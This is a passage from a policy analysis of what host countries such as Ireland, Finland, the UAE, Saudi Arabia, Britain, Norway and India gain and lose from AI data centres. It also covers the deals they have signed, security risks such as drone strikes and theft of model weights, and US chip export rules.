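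Leicht accepts much of this. He thinks a host would need to offer large tax breaks to persuade a developer to move part of its business for tax purposes, and that the revenue "wouldn't be that impressive". But he argues that even a small slice would matter if AI companies came to earn a large share of national income. The Future Society lists a similar argument among the possible benefits for Europe, and notes that the concessions needed to attract investment could offset the gains.

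A government can more reliably tax what the company can't move, such as the data centre building and the electricity it uses, but these taxes raise little compared with the loss Leicht fears. Ireland collected about €47 billion in taxes on employment in 2024. If AI cut that by 5 per cent, an arbitrary figure, the state would lose €2.35 billion a year. Business rates on all of Ireland's 1,543 MW of data centres bring in about €93 million. Even 10 GW of data centres would pay only about €1.1 billion under Finland's new electricity tax.

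Host countries could charge AI companies more. Finland's tax increase is about 0.5 per cent of what a megawatt of new AI chips could earn in its first year, so a much higher tax need not make a site unprofitable, though it could still send the developer to a cheaper country. Hosting would protect the tax base much better if the main host countries agreed on a minimum charge and stopped using tax holidays to compete for data centres.

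### Electricity, water and land

Irish data centres used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, or 23 per cent of the country's metered electricity, up from 5 per cent in 2015. Figures from Ireland's Central Statistics Office imply that data centres accounted for more than three-quarters of the growth in consumption over those ten years.

Data centres take grid capacity that others could have used, and they can also make everyone else's electricity more expensive. In a wholesale market, the cheapest power stations run first, and the most expensive one needed sets the price for all of them. Data centres draw power day and night, so Ireland has to run gas plants more often, and gas sets the price more often. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *The Cost of Data Centres* modelled this effect and estimated that it cost the average household €360 in total between 2015 and 2023. The group's *The cost of data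 centre growth in Ireland* puts the total for all households at €715 million and projects another €1.43 billion between 2025 and 2034.

A campaign group commissioned those estimates, and they depend on what the model assumes would have happened without the data centres. They also leave out the effect on businesses. RTÉ reported that the cost had reached about €90 per household a year. That comes to almost €180 million across roughly two million homes, or about €130,000 for each megawatt of data centre capacity then running. KPMG's study did not estimate the effect on household bills.

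Each megawatt of data centres in Ireland also accounts for about 1,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and together the data centres produce about 4 per cent of national emissions. Operators have helped to finance new wind and solar farms by agreeing to buy their output, including about 930 MW for Microsoft. KPMG acknowledges that gas plants still have to run when there is too little wind and sun.

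How much water a data centre uses depends on the site. According to KPMG, 100 MW of data centres in Ireland uses about 144,000 litres a day, and the country's whole data centre industry takes 0.13 per cent of the public supply. AMRO's figure for a site of that size in Malaysia is 4.2 million litres a day, almost 30 times as much. Ireland is cool, and most of its large data centres recirculate their cooling water. In a hot country where data centres rely on evaporation for cooling, the local water supply could be a serious constraint.

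Data centre buildings need little land. A large Irish one covers about four football pitches and averages 43 MW. Generating power beside the data centre takes much more land. The planned Lanarkshire site, with its wind and solar parks, would cover 9,000 acres.

### Gains and costs per megawatt

The main sums of money for each country look like this:

| Host | Gain per MW a year | Cost per MW a year |
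|---|---|---|
| Ireland | €60,000 in rates; €87,000 in tax on jobs | About €130,000 on household electricity bills |
| Finland | About €110,000 in extra electricity tax since July 2026 | The same amount forgone before July 2026 |
| India | About $75,000 in company tax, if the data centre firm doesn't own the chips | Up to $600,000 in forgone tax |

Each row includes only some of the gains and losses. The Irish row leaves out corporation tax, emissions and the wages themselves. Some of what households pay goes to Irish power companies, so their loss is not entirely a loss to Ireland. Many people in data centre jobs would otherwise work elsewhere and pay tax there.

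Ireland's gains and costs are close enough that whether the country gains overall depends on the electricity system. A country with spare clean power can add a data centre without raising prices much, so most of the rates and wages are a net gain. Where gas sets the price and the grid is full, other customers may pay about as much in higher bills as the state collects.

### Terms that change the balance

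A host country can gain more from a data centre by attaching conditions. In Lanarkshire, where the state guarantees part of the developer's debt, the plan includes a £540 million fund for the local community over 15 years. The UK Government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026) lists skills training, after-school coding clubs, charities and food banks among the fund's uses. At the full 500 MW, the fund would pay £36 million a year, or £72,000 per megawatt, which is similar to Irish business rates.

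The fund would pay less than half of what the British government's electricity discount could save a site of that size. Savings for other customers offset part of the discount. Scotland often has more wind power than the lines to England can carry, so customers pay wind farms to switch off. A large new user north of the bottleneck reduces those payments.

The value of a community fund also depends on its contract. If the payments do not rise with prices, inflation of 2 per cent a year would cut their real value by about a quarter by the fifteenth year. Residents would also want to know what they are owed if the developer builds only half the site or sells it.

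A host can also make the developer pay for grid works. Ireland recovers the cost of these works through regulated network charges. Britain is drafting rules that would let developers build high-voltage connections themselves and then either operate them or hand them over, according to CMS. A host still has to make sure the developer doesn't recover the money later through everyone's bills.

Finland's conditions also concern electricity. According to Metsähallitus' *Roadmap for Finnish data centres*, the country wants projects that help to organise new generation and cut their demand when electricity is most expensive. The abandoned support scheme would have covered only data centres that met certain criteria, as IEA's *Lowering electricity tax level of class II* notes. Without it, Finland needs another way to encourage data centres to meet its conditions, such as faster grid connections.

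Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and some of that heat can warm buildings. In Tallaght, near Dublin, waste heat from Amazon supplies public buildings and homes. The Lanarkshire developers are exploring the same for a new hospital. The heat is usually lukewarm, so using it requires heat pumps and nearby customers, and a remote site chosen for its spare electricity may have neither.

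Malaysia requires up to 40 per cent local content in data centre projects. A developer could hardly reach that level if the total included the cost of imported chips, so the rule's effect depends on which costs it covers.

A share of the computing capacity could be worth more than any of these. Renting 3 per cent of a new 100 MW site would cost about $6 million a month at first, so a host given that share free would receive much more than the €500,000 a month that Irish councils would collect in rates on the whole site. The value falls as the chips age, unless the agreement also covers their replacements. If the host pays the market price for its share, it gains a guaranteed supply but no income. In either case, the host needs universities, hospitals or companies ready to use the machines, or the right to rent them out.

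## What have the deals so far exchanged?

Few governments that host AI data centres have secured a share of the machines. In the deals signed so far, hosts have mostly received permission to buy American chips, investment pledges from companies, or general promises of cooperation. The table compares six projects in five countries. Entries marked "Reported" are based only on press accounts.

| Project | What the host gave | What it received in writing | Owner of site and chips | Size announced | Size running | Status in late 2026 |
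|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Abu Dhabi campus, including Stargate UAE | Land, power, and matching investment in US data centres | Licence-free chips for the government and approved companies | G42 builds the site; G42 and American partners run it | 5 GW | None confirmed | First 200 MW expected this year; layout under review (reported) |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain's sites | State backing for Humain; investment pledges in the US | Approval to buy up to 35,000 chips | Humain, with xAI and Nvidia as partners | 500 MW with xAI; 84 MW with Nvidia | None confirmed | Nvidia programme due to start by December |
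| UK: Stargate UK | A growth zone with help on planning and power | A non-binding memorandum | Nscale, with OpenAI as customer | 8,000 chips, later 31,000 | None | Paused since April |
| Norway: Narvik | No concession reported | A company promise of priority for local users | Nscale | 230 MW | None confirmed | Microsoft has replaced OpenAI as customer |
| Norway: Tydal | No concession reported | Nothing reported | Bitdeer has the site; Volta rents it and supplies the computing | 133 MW | None confirmed | Six-year contract with Anthropic (reported) |
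| India: Google's Visakhapatnam hub | A tax holiday until 2047 | An investment pledge of about $15 billion | Google, with Indian partners | About 1 GW | None confirmed | Investment planned to 2030 |

### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirati deal is the largest, and the two governments have published more about it than about most others. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build a 5 GW campus across ten square miles of Abu Dhabi and run it with several American companies. The announcement reserves the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. So although G42 would build the site, Emirati users would mostly rent from firms approved by the U.S. government.

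The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes both the cluster in Abu Dhabi and an Emirati investment in OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion and says the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

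The number of chips on offer has changed several times. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get 20 per cent of them, or 100,000 a year, and American companies operating in the country would get the rest. That quota rests on press reports. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips for G42, as Hancock (2026) recounts in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. That is about a third of G42's reported share for a single year.

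A recent Saudi plan pairs about 27,000 chips with up to 84 MW of power, or roughly 3 kW per chip. At that ratio, those 35,000 chips would need about 110 MW, a little over half of the first 200 MW phase of Stargate UAE.

The UAE's ambassador announced on 8 May 2026 that the first batch of chips had arrived, but did not say how many it contained. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reports that the approval depended on security assurances and a controlled environment for the technology, under joint American and Emirati oversight.

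In July Washington went much further, with a rule that lets the UAE government and approved companies obtain advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, 2026). The rule names G42 and its subsidiary Core42 as approved, but only for 270 days. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A* explains that their approval then lapses unless they become "U.S. companies" or apply to keep it. The rule took effect on 10 July, so the 270 days end in early April 2027.

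G42 seems ready to meet the first condition. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become an American company with mostly American investors (Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*). If this plan goes ahead, most of the ownership could pass to Americans, even though the UAE is the main example of a host that owns its machines.

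The UAE has given several things in return for this access. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said in July that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own buildout with investment in American AI infrastructure. When the two governments announced the framework in 2025, Washington described the American data centres as at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. At $30 billion per gigawatt, matching the whole campus would cost the UAE about $150 billion, and it could not tax or regulate the data centres it paid for.

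Khaleej Times also reports an Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. This covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI, so the total does not measure what the Emirates offered in exchange for chips.

The Wall Street Journal gives more weight to the war with Iran. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. An American official said this had shown the White House that the country was a reliable ally. Critics point instead to a $500 million investment in a Trump family cryptocurrency company by a group including Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Under either explanation, a government that offers only land and electricity is unlikely to get the same terms.

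The data centre is behind its original schedule. In December 2025 the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund expected the first phase to be finished in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025). In May the ambassador said that the first 200 MW would come online "very soon". In late October that capacity was still only expected, and the rest of the campus was only planned, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). At full size the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

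Six people told Reuters that the government was revising the plan after Iran's attacks, and four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, but that it keeps the details under continuous review.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has offered something similar and received less. In November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data centre for xAI with Humain, the Saudi government's AI company. Humain said the same week that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips, about 6 per cent of that number.

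On the same visit, the crown prince raised his country's pledged investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Like the Emirati pledge, it covers much more than AI, and nobody has published a formula linking it to the number of chips.

Humain's near-term plans are much smaller than either headline. Hancock reports that in October 2026 Humain announced a programme with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, starting in the last quarter of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027. The 84 MW is about a sixth of the power announced for the xAI site.

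The July rule for the UAE does not extend to Saudi Arabia, so the Saudi company Humain still needs American permission for chips beyond those already approved. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that no other country in the Middle East, including Israel, has the UAE's status. The Emirati role in the war is a more likely reason for the different treatment than money alone, since both countries had large investment pledges and state-backed AI companies.

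Both Gulf programmes also depend heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dealt personally with Gulf leaders until his downfall in November 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the existing deals should survive because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also expects Nvidia to honour its contracts, but to pay more attention to compliance and make fewer splashy announcements. Fewer announcements might do the Gulf little harm, since it has already announced far more capacity than it has chips to fill.

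### Britain

The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal shows that a memorandum can commit both sides to very little. The two governments signed it in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, it covers nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, common standards, and the promotion of data centre and AI exports. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* describes it as non-binding.

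Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave pledged £31 billion of investment alongside the memorandum. Many reports called the whole package a £31 billion deal, which made the companies' pledges sound like a promise from Washington.

The United States stopped work on the deal three months later. British officials confirmed the pause in December, and a Reuters report carried by ThePrint said the American complaints were about Britain's food safety restrictions, online safety rules and digital services tax. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted "substantial progress" in trade talks before work resumed. China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) quotes the American statement, which invoked Section III of the memorandum. That section ties the technology deal to progress on a wider trade agreement from May 2025, so Washington could halt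 the work within the memorandum's terms.

A British official called the American tactics "hardball negotiating", according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. Britain's digital tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and raises about £800 million a year. At the Irish level of business rates and tax on jobs, Britain would need more than 6 GW of data centres to replace that money, about four times what Ireland has.

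In February 2026 the US and British governments tentatively resumed talks on civil nuclear technology and a joint fusion summit, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. Neither would bring a data centre to Britain soon. In August, after Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff, Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Ministers had insisted in December 2025 that they would not trade away the tax or Britain's digital rules. By late October the disputes over the tax and the online safety rules were still unresolved, and Kirkwood described the deal's revival as partial.

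Stargate UK failed for different reasons. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced it in September 2025 for sites in north-east England. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports plans for 8,000 chips, rising to 31,000 over time. At 3 kilowatts per chip, that is about 25 MW, rising to nearly 100 MW. OpenAI had agreed only to explore renting this capacity from Nscale.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* identifies copyright as the main regulatory concern and suggests that wider uncertainties may also have driven the decision.

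The stated reasons are plausible but don't fully explain the timing. British electricity was already among the most expensive in Europe when OpenAI announced the project, and the argument over AI and copyright was well under way. OpenAI itself had changed more since then. It was cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’* reports that in March it had also reorganised its Stargate team to rent more servers from cloud companies instead of building its own data centres. Cheaper electricity might have kept Britain among the remaining sites, but OpenAI would still have been under pressure to reduce their number.

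Britain's firmest commitment so far is its own loan guarantee in Lanarkshire. A tenant has signed a lease there, whereas no tenant ever signed one for Stargate UK.

### Norway

Norway has attracted business from both OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently without a bargain between governments like the Emirati one. OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 as a 230 MW data centre near Narvik, in the far north, where hydropower is plentiful. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker were to build it. OpenAI said Norwegian start-ups and researchers would have priority access to some of the computing capacity. Few of these projects have published promises of capacity for local users.

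Microsoft has since taken over the capacity meant for OpenAI. This worked out well for the builders, who found a richer tenant and kept the project going. Norwegian start-ups may have done less well, because OpenAI made its promise to them as part of its own project, and a new tenant does not automatically inherit it. A host that wants capacity for its own users would be safer putting that condition in the permit or the land agreement, so that it applies to whoever rents the building.

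Nscale is further along with construction in Norway than in Britain. In August 2026 it had one Norwegian data centre in operation and another about to open, according to ITPro's *Reports*, while its site in Essex was still at the planning stage. It is building in Glomfjord and Narvik, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg*.

The contract at Tydal, in central Norway, is a more ordinary purchase. In August 2026 Volta, a neocloud founded that January by former executives of the investment firm Brookfield, announced a six-year, $10 billion agreement with an AI laboratory. Verdict's *Volta secures $10bn AI lab partnership, $5bn infrastructure programme* reports that the deal covers 133 MW of capacity and uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Volta did not name its customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, citing people familiar with the matter.

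The $10 billion deal involves two contracts (Inc. Russia, 2026). Anthropic pays Volta for computing, and a Volta subsidiary rents the site for 16 years from Bitdeer, a company that began in bitcoin mining. Bitdeer expects about $4.7 billion from the lease, or just under $300 million a year, while Anthropic's payments average almost $1.7 billion a year. Less than a fifth of Anthropic's payments therefore goes on rent, and Bitdeer, which receives it, is based in Singapore. The rest has to cover the chips, Volta's other costs and its profit.

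The lease also outlasts Anthropic's contract by ten years. If Anthropic leaves after six years, Volta will still owe Bitdeer nearly $3 billion, which may partly explain why investors later demanded more than 11 per cent to lend to Volta. The risk falls on Volta's lenders and on Bitdeer. Norwegian taxpayers bear any of it only if the state has guaranteed some of the debt, and neither Verdict nor Inc. Russia mentions a guarantee.

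It is less clear whether the Norwegian state gave or received anything else. The known terms at Tydal are between companies, with no reported subsidy, reserved capacity or promise of access to Anthropic's models. But the reports describe a commercial contract, so a tax concession or grid agreement could exist separately. Norway will in any case collect whatever ordinary taxes apply to the site.

The largest contracts were still going to the United States. In the same month, Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 MW. Although the Norwegian company Aker is a large shareholder in Nscale, the site is in West Virginia. Anthropic would pay about $16 million a year for each megawatt there, compared with $12.5 million at Tydal. The two prices may not cover the same services, but Norway does not look like the more expensive location.

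### India

Unlike the other offers, India's tax holiday is written into law and open to any foreign company that qualifies, so companies don't have to negotiate for it or rely on a minister's promise.

In October 2025 Google announced the largest single project, an investment of about $15 billion over five years in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. It includes a data centre campus of around a gigawatt with the Indian companies AdaniConneX and Airtel. Google made the pledge before the tax holiday, but at the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated, India could forgo up to $600 million a year in tax if the whole gigawatt served foreign customers and qualified for the holiday.

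An automatic concession gives a company certainty, which is valuable for a building meant to last decades, but the host loses its main chance to ask for something in return. India can't withhold the exemption from a qualifying company that refuses to reserve capacity for Indian universities, because the law doesn't make that a condition. The UAE kept its side of the exchange negotiable and got better access to chips, but it had to lobby two American administrations and make large promises.

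### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's AI "gigafactories" are meant to give European companies, researchers and public bodies large clusters on which to train and run their own models, whereas the data centres in Abu Dhabi and Tydal mainly serve American developers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At 3 kilowatts per chip, each would need about 300 MW, more than twice as much as the Tydal site.

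Public money covers a much larger share of a gigafactory's cost. Under its scheme, the EU can fund up to 17 per cent of computing equipment costs, and the participating countries must contribute at least as much. Private investors supply the rest. The public funders receive computing time in return, which none of the governments in the table is known to have obtained through its deal.

That makes the gigafactory the better arrangement for a government that already knows who will use the machines. It also leaves the government with more of the risk, because a gigafactory has to find customers, while an American developer that rents a foreign data centre brings its own. Leicht raised this objection early on. The EU would also still buy most of its chips from American designers, so its gigafactories would need the same supplier and export permissions as G42.

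Member states can pursue both approaches at once. France backs the European programme and has also courted private developers, with mixed results. The Fluidstack project that fell through was based on a memorandum the French government signed in February 2025.

### Which promises were binding

The firmest promises in these deals are contracts between companies. Volta and Bitdeer can sue a tenant that stops paying. But the host state is usually not a party to such contracts, so it can't enforce them or demand a share of what they provide.

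Some of the governments' own commitments are also law. India's tax holiday binds its tax authority and the July rule binds American export officials, though a legislature or ministry can still change them. The American rule protects its beneficiary less, because the UAE has no vote on American rules and G42's approval expires automatically.

The remaining promises are political. Britain could not sue the United States for pausing the Technology Prosperity Deal, and ministers had no contract with OpenAI to enforce. The Emirati and Saudi investment pledges may be no easier to enforce in court, but Washington can respond by approving fewer chips. Hosts have no comparable leverage over a developer that hasn't built anything yet.

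The projects in the table add up to about 7 GW. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi and the site at Narvik are closest to opening. Even if both opened at full size before the end of 2026, they would account for about 430 MW, or 6 per cent of the total.

Part of that gap exists because data centres take time to build. If Stargate UAE opened in December, it would have taken about 19 months from its announcement, compared with the 22 months from approval that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for the UAE. The project is behind its own schedule but not slow by industry standards. Most of the other projects are younger, and their low running capacity in 2026 is a poor guide to their capacity in 2029.

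Stargate UK had a site, chips on offer and a government eager to approve it, but OpenAI had not committed to rent any capacity, so more time would not have helped. At Tydal, by contrast, a customer had agreed to pay for 133 MW for six years before Volta announced the project.

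## What risks does Washington see, and what control does it keep?

The projects in Abu Dhabi, Tydal and elsewhere depend on American-designed chips, so the US government has some control even over deals it did not sign. Export law lets it decide who may receive the chips and, since November 2026, limit whom the data centres serve. In June it also used export law to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. These powers work best for limiting Chinese access to chips. They are much less useful against risks from a host country's laws, and no use against drone attacks.

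### The dangers of building abroad

Brookings groups the risks into theft, host-country law, dependence and physical attack. Its August 2026 paper begins a nine-month project, so it defines these risks but does not yet estimate how likely they are.

An AI data centre holds chips, software, training data and model weights in one place. A foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee could copy the weights, sabotage the machines, or gain hidden access and change how a model behaves. Copying leaves the original weights in place, so the owner may not notice. Thieves can also take the chips. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while some other designs are much harder to steal.

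The host government may have legal powers to demand data from the operator or force the operator to change how it runs its services. Treaty allies have such powers too. Early in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers.

The risk of dependence builds more slowly. If much of American AI came to rely on foreign sites, host countries could use that reliance as leverage in a dispute, and moving out would be expensive. Brookings adds that Washington might end up promising to defend the sites.

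An enemy can stop a whole cluster without destroying the chips, by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators. Operators can build underground or jam drones, but these defences are costly and may fail against a long campaign with cheap drones. Even a host that signs an agreement not to interfere with a data centre can't guarantee that nobody will bomb it.

Brookings is most concerned about sites that develop frontier models, through training or through inference for research. For the two main kinds of work, the risks look roughly like this:

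| Risk | Training | Inference | Treaty ally or Gulf partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Exposes unreleased models, data and methods | Exposes finished weights and users' requests | Gulf states' ties to China add to the risk |
| Host-country law | Host could restrict the data or halt the work | Host could demand users' data | Both have such powers; an ally's are usually more predictable |
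| Dependence | High, because few other sites are large enough | Lower, if other sites have room for the work | A treaty ally has more to lose from a rupture |
| Physical attack | Stops the work until another large cluster is free | Interrupts service at once | Much higher in the Gulf at present |

Inference is less safe to send abroad than people often assume, because every site that runs it needs a copy of the model's weights. A developer that serves the same model from twenty data centres has twenty copies to protect, and a thief needs only one. Dividing inference among many sites does reduce dependence, and it makes a single drone strike matter less.

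### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On Saturday 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with drones and missiles against the UAE, Bahrain and other Gulf states, as Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports. Early on Sunday, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. Another exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it.

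Amazon initially blamed unspecified "objects" for a fire that led the authorities to cut power to a cluster of its UAE data centres, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, a Reuters report. Amazon expected repairs to take at least a day. Late on Monday it confirmed the direct hits, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and fire-suppression systems had caused water damage at some sites. Amazon now expected a "prolonged" recovery.

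Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region went offline. A zone is one or more data centres with separate power and networks. Customers often keep copies of their systems in several zones to survive the loss of one, but this protects them much less when an enemy attacks two on the same day.

Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf disrupted roughly 60 AWS services (The Record, *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*). Banks, payment companies, and ride-hailing and food delivery apps had outages. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the very largest.

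According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its work. Whether or not the Bahrain site supported those operations, a bank that rents machines from the same company as an army can lose service because of a war in which it has no part.

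### The effect on insurance and returns

Iran later threatened other AI sites, including Stargate UAE. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude war damage, so owners in the Gulf have to buy separate cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of cover rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million. Insurers also reduced how much they would cover.

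Their financial model puts the UAE 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States if there is no war. They then tested two war scenarios:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Extra construction cost, excluding IT equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance each year | 0.5% of capital spending | 1% of capital spending |
| UAE returns compared with the US | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

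For a 100 MW site worth about $10 billion in the United States, the UAE's $350 million advantage becomes a shortfall of about $170 million in a short war, or $780 million in a long one. In a long war, the UAE drops to sixth of the ten countries.

Even the larger shortfall is less than the $877 million that an 18-month delay would cost the American site, so a developer facing a long wait at home might still choose the UAE during a war.

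The scenarios may underestimate insurance costs. The wartime quote was 5 per cent of the insured sum, far above the 1 per cent of capital spending assumed for a long war. At 5 per cent, insuring $3 billion of buildings and chips would cost a developer $150 million a year. Over twelve years, those premiums would have a present value of about $1.3 billion before tax at the model's discount rate. Few owners would pay that much for that long, because premiums should fall when the fighting stops, but even two or three such years would be expensive.

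These are costs to the owner. The scenarios leave out the losses of customers whose systems fail, and the harm to the United States if someone steals a frontier model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the market may not price in the risks of concentrating data centres in the Gulf. A company choosing a site has little reason to count losses that fall on others, which is an argument for government limits.

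### How chip licences work

Washington's main instrument is the export licence, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on four things:

1. **The chip.** BIS scores each chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), the strictest category starts at 4,800, or lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area. An H100 scores about 16,000.
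2. **The destination.** China and other countries under an American arms embargo need a licence. Most treaty allies don't.
3. **The buyer.** A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even for a data centre somewhere else. This requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026).
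4. **The use.** Since November 2026, the supplier must also consider who will rent the data centre's computing capacity.

BIS can refuse an application or attach conditions to its approval. BIS (2026) published one set of conditions in January, when it began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the global production capacity available to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips.

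Washington has moved from approving chip shipments to the UAE to approving the companies that receive them. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can receive advanced chips there without a licence: government agencies, eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and, until April, G42 and Core42. State-owned Emirati companies don't count as part of the government. Companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the State Department and the president's national security adviser.

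The recipient and every end user must be on the list. But the licence exemption does not distinguish between training and inference, so an approved company could use chips in Abu Dhabi for either. Brookings treats that distinction as central, because losing a frontier training cluster would be much more serious than losing one of many inference sites.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to settle these questions worldwide by sorting countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including the UK, Japan, Norway and South Korea, could obtain advanced chips largely without restriction. Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau, could not obtain them. All other countries, including India, the UAE and even some NATO members such as Poland, faced limits.

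The rule would also have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because the eighteen allies would have been exempt from most chip restrictions, an American company choosing between Norway and the UAE would have known in advance that a Norwegian site would be easier to supply.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*. The Trump administration then negotiated with individual countries, beginning with the Gulf. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, so some accounts date its end to May 2025 and others to November 2026.

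The formal repeal also removed the unenforced control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A developer copying a frontier model to a data centre abroad now faces no standing licence requirement specifically for the weights. Washington can still use more general rules or write to a particular company, but it often has to rely on the company's own security.

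### The rule in force since November 2026

The replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies renting the chips they can't buy. Its licences for five named countries favour American-owned data centres. Its most important other provision applies everywhere, including in treaty allies.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to the computing power of about 750 H100s. If each chip needs 1.5 kW, as at xAI's Colossus, 750 chips would use just over 1 MW, or about 1 per cent of the capacity of a 100 MW site.

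An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several linked data centres, because BIS counts the centres together. The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre in Finland takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission. American operators aren't exempt from this part of the rule. The only notable exception is for systems that just recommend products or content.

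An allied host can keep buying American chips, but its data centres must find out who owns their customers. If an operator won't give its supplier enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows about a prohibited use. Operators that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The Commerce Department has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

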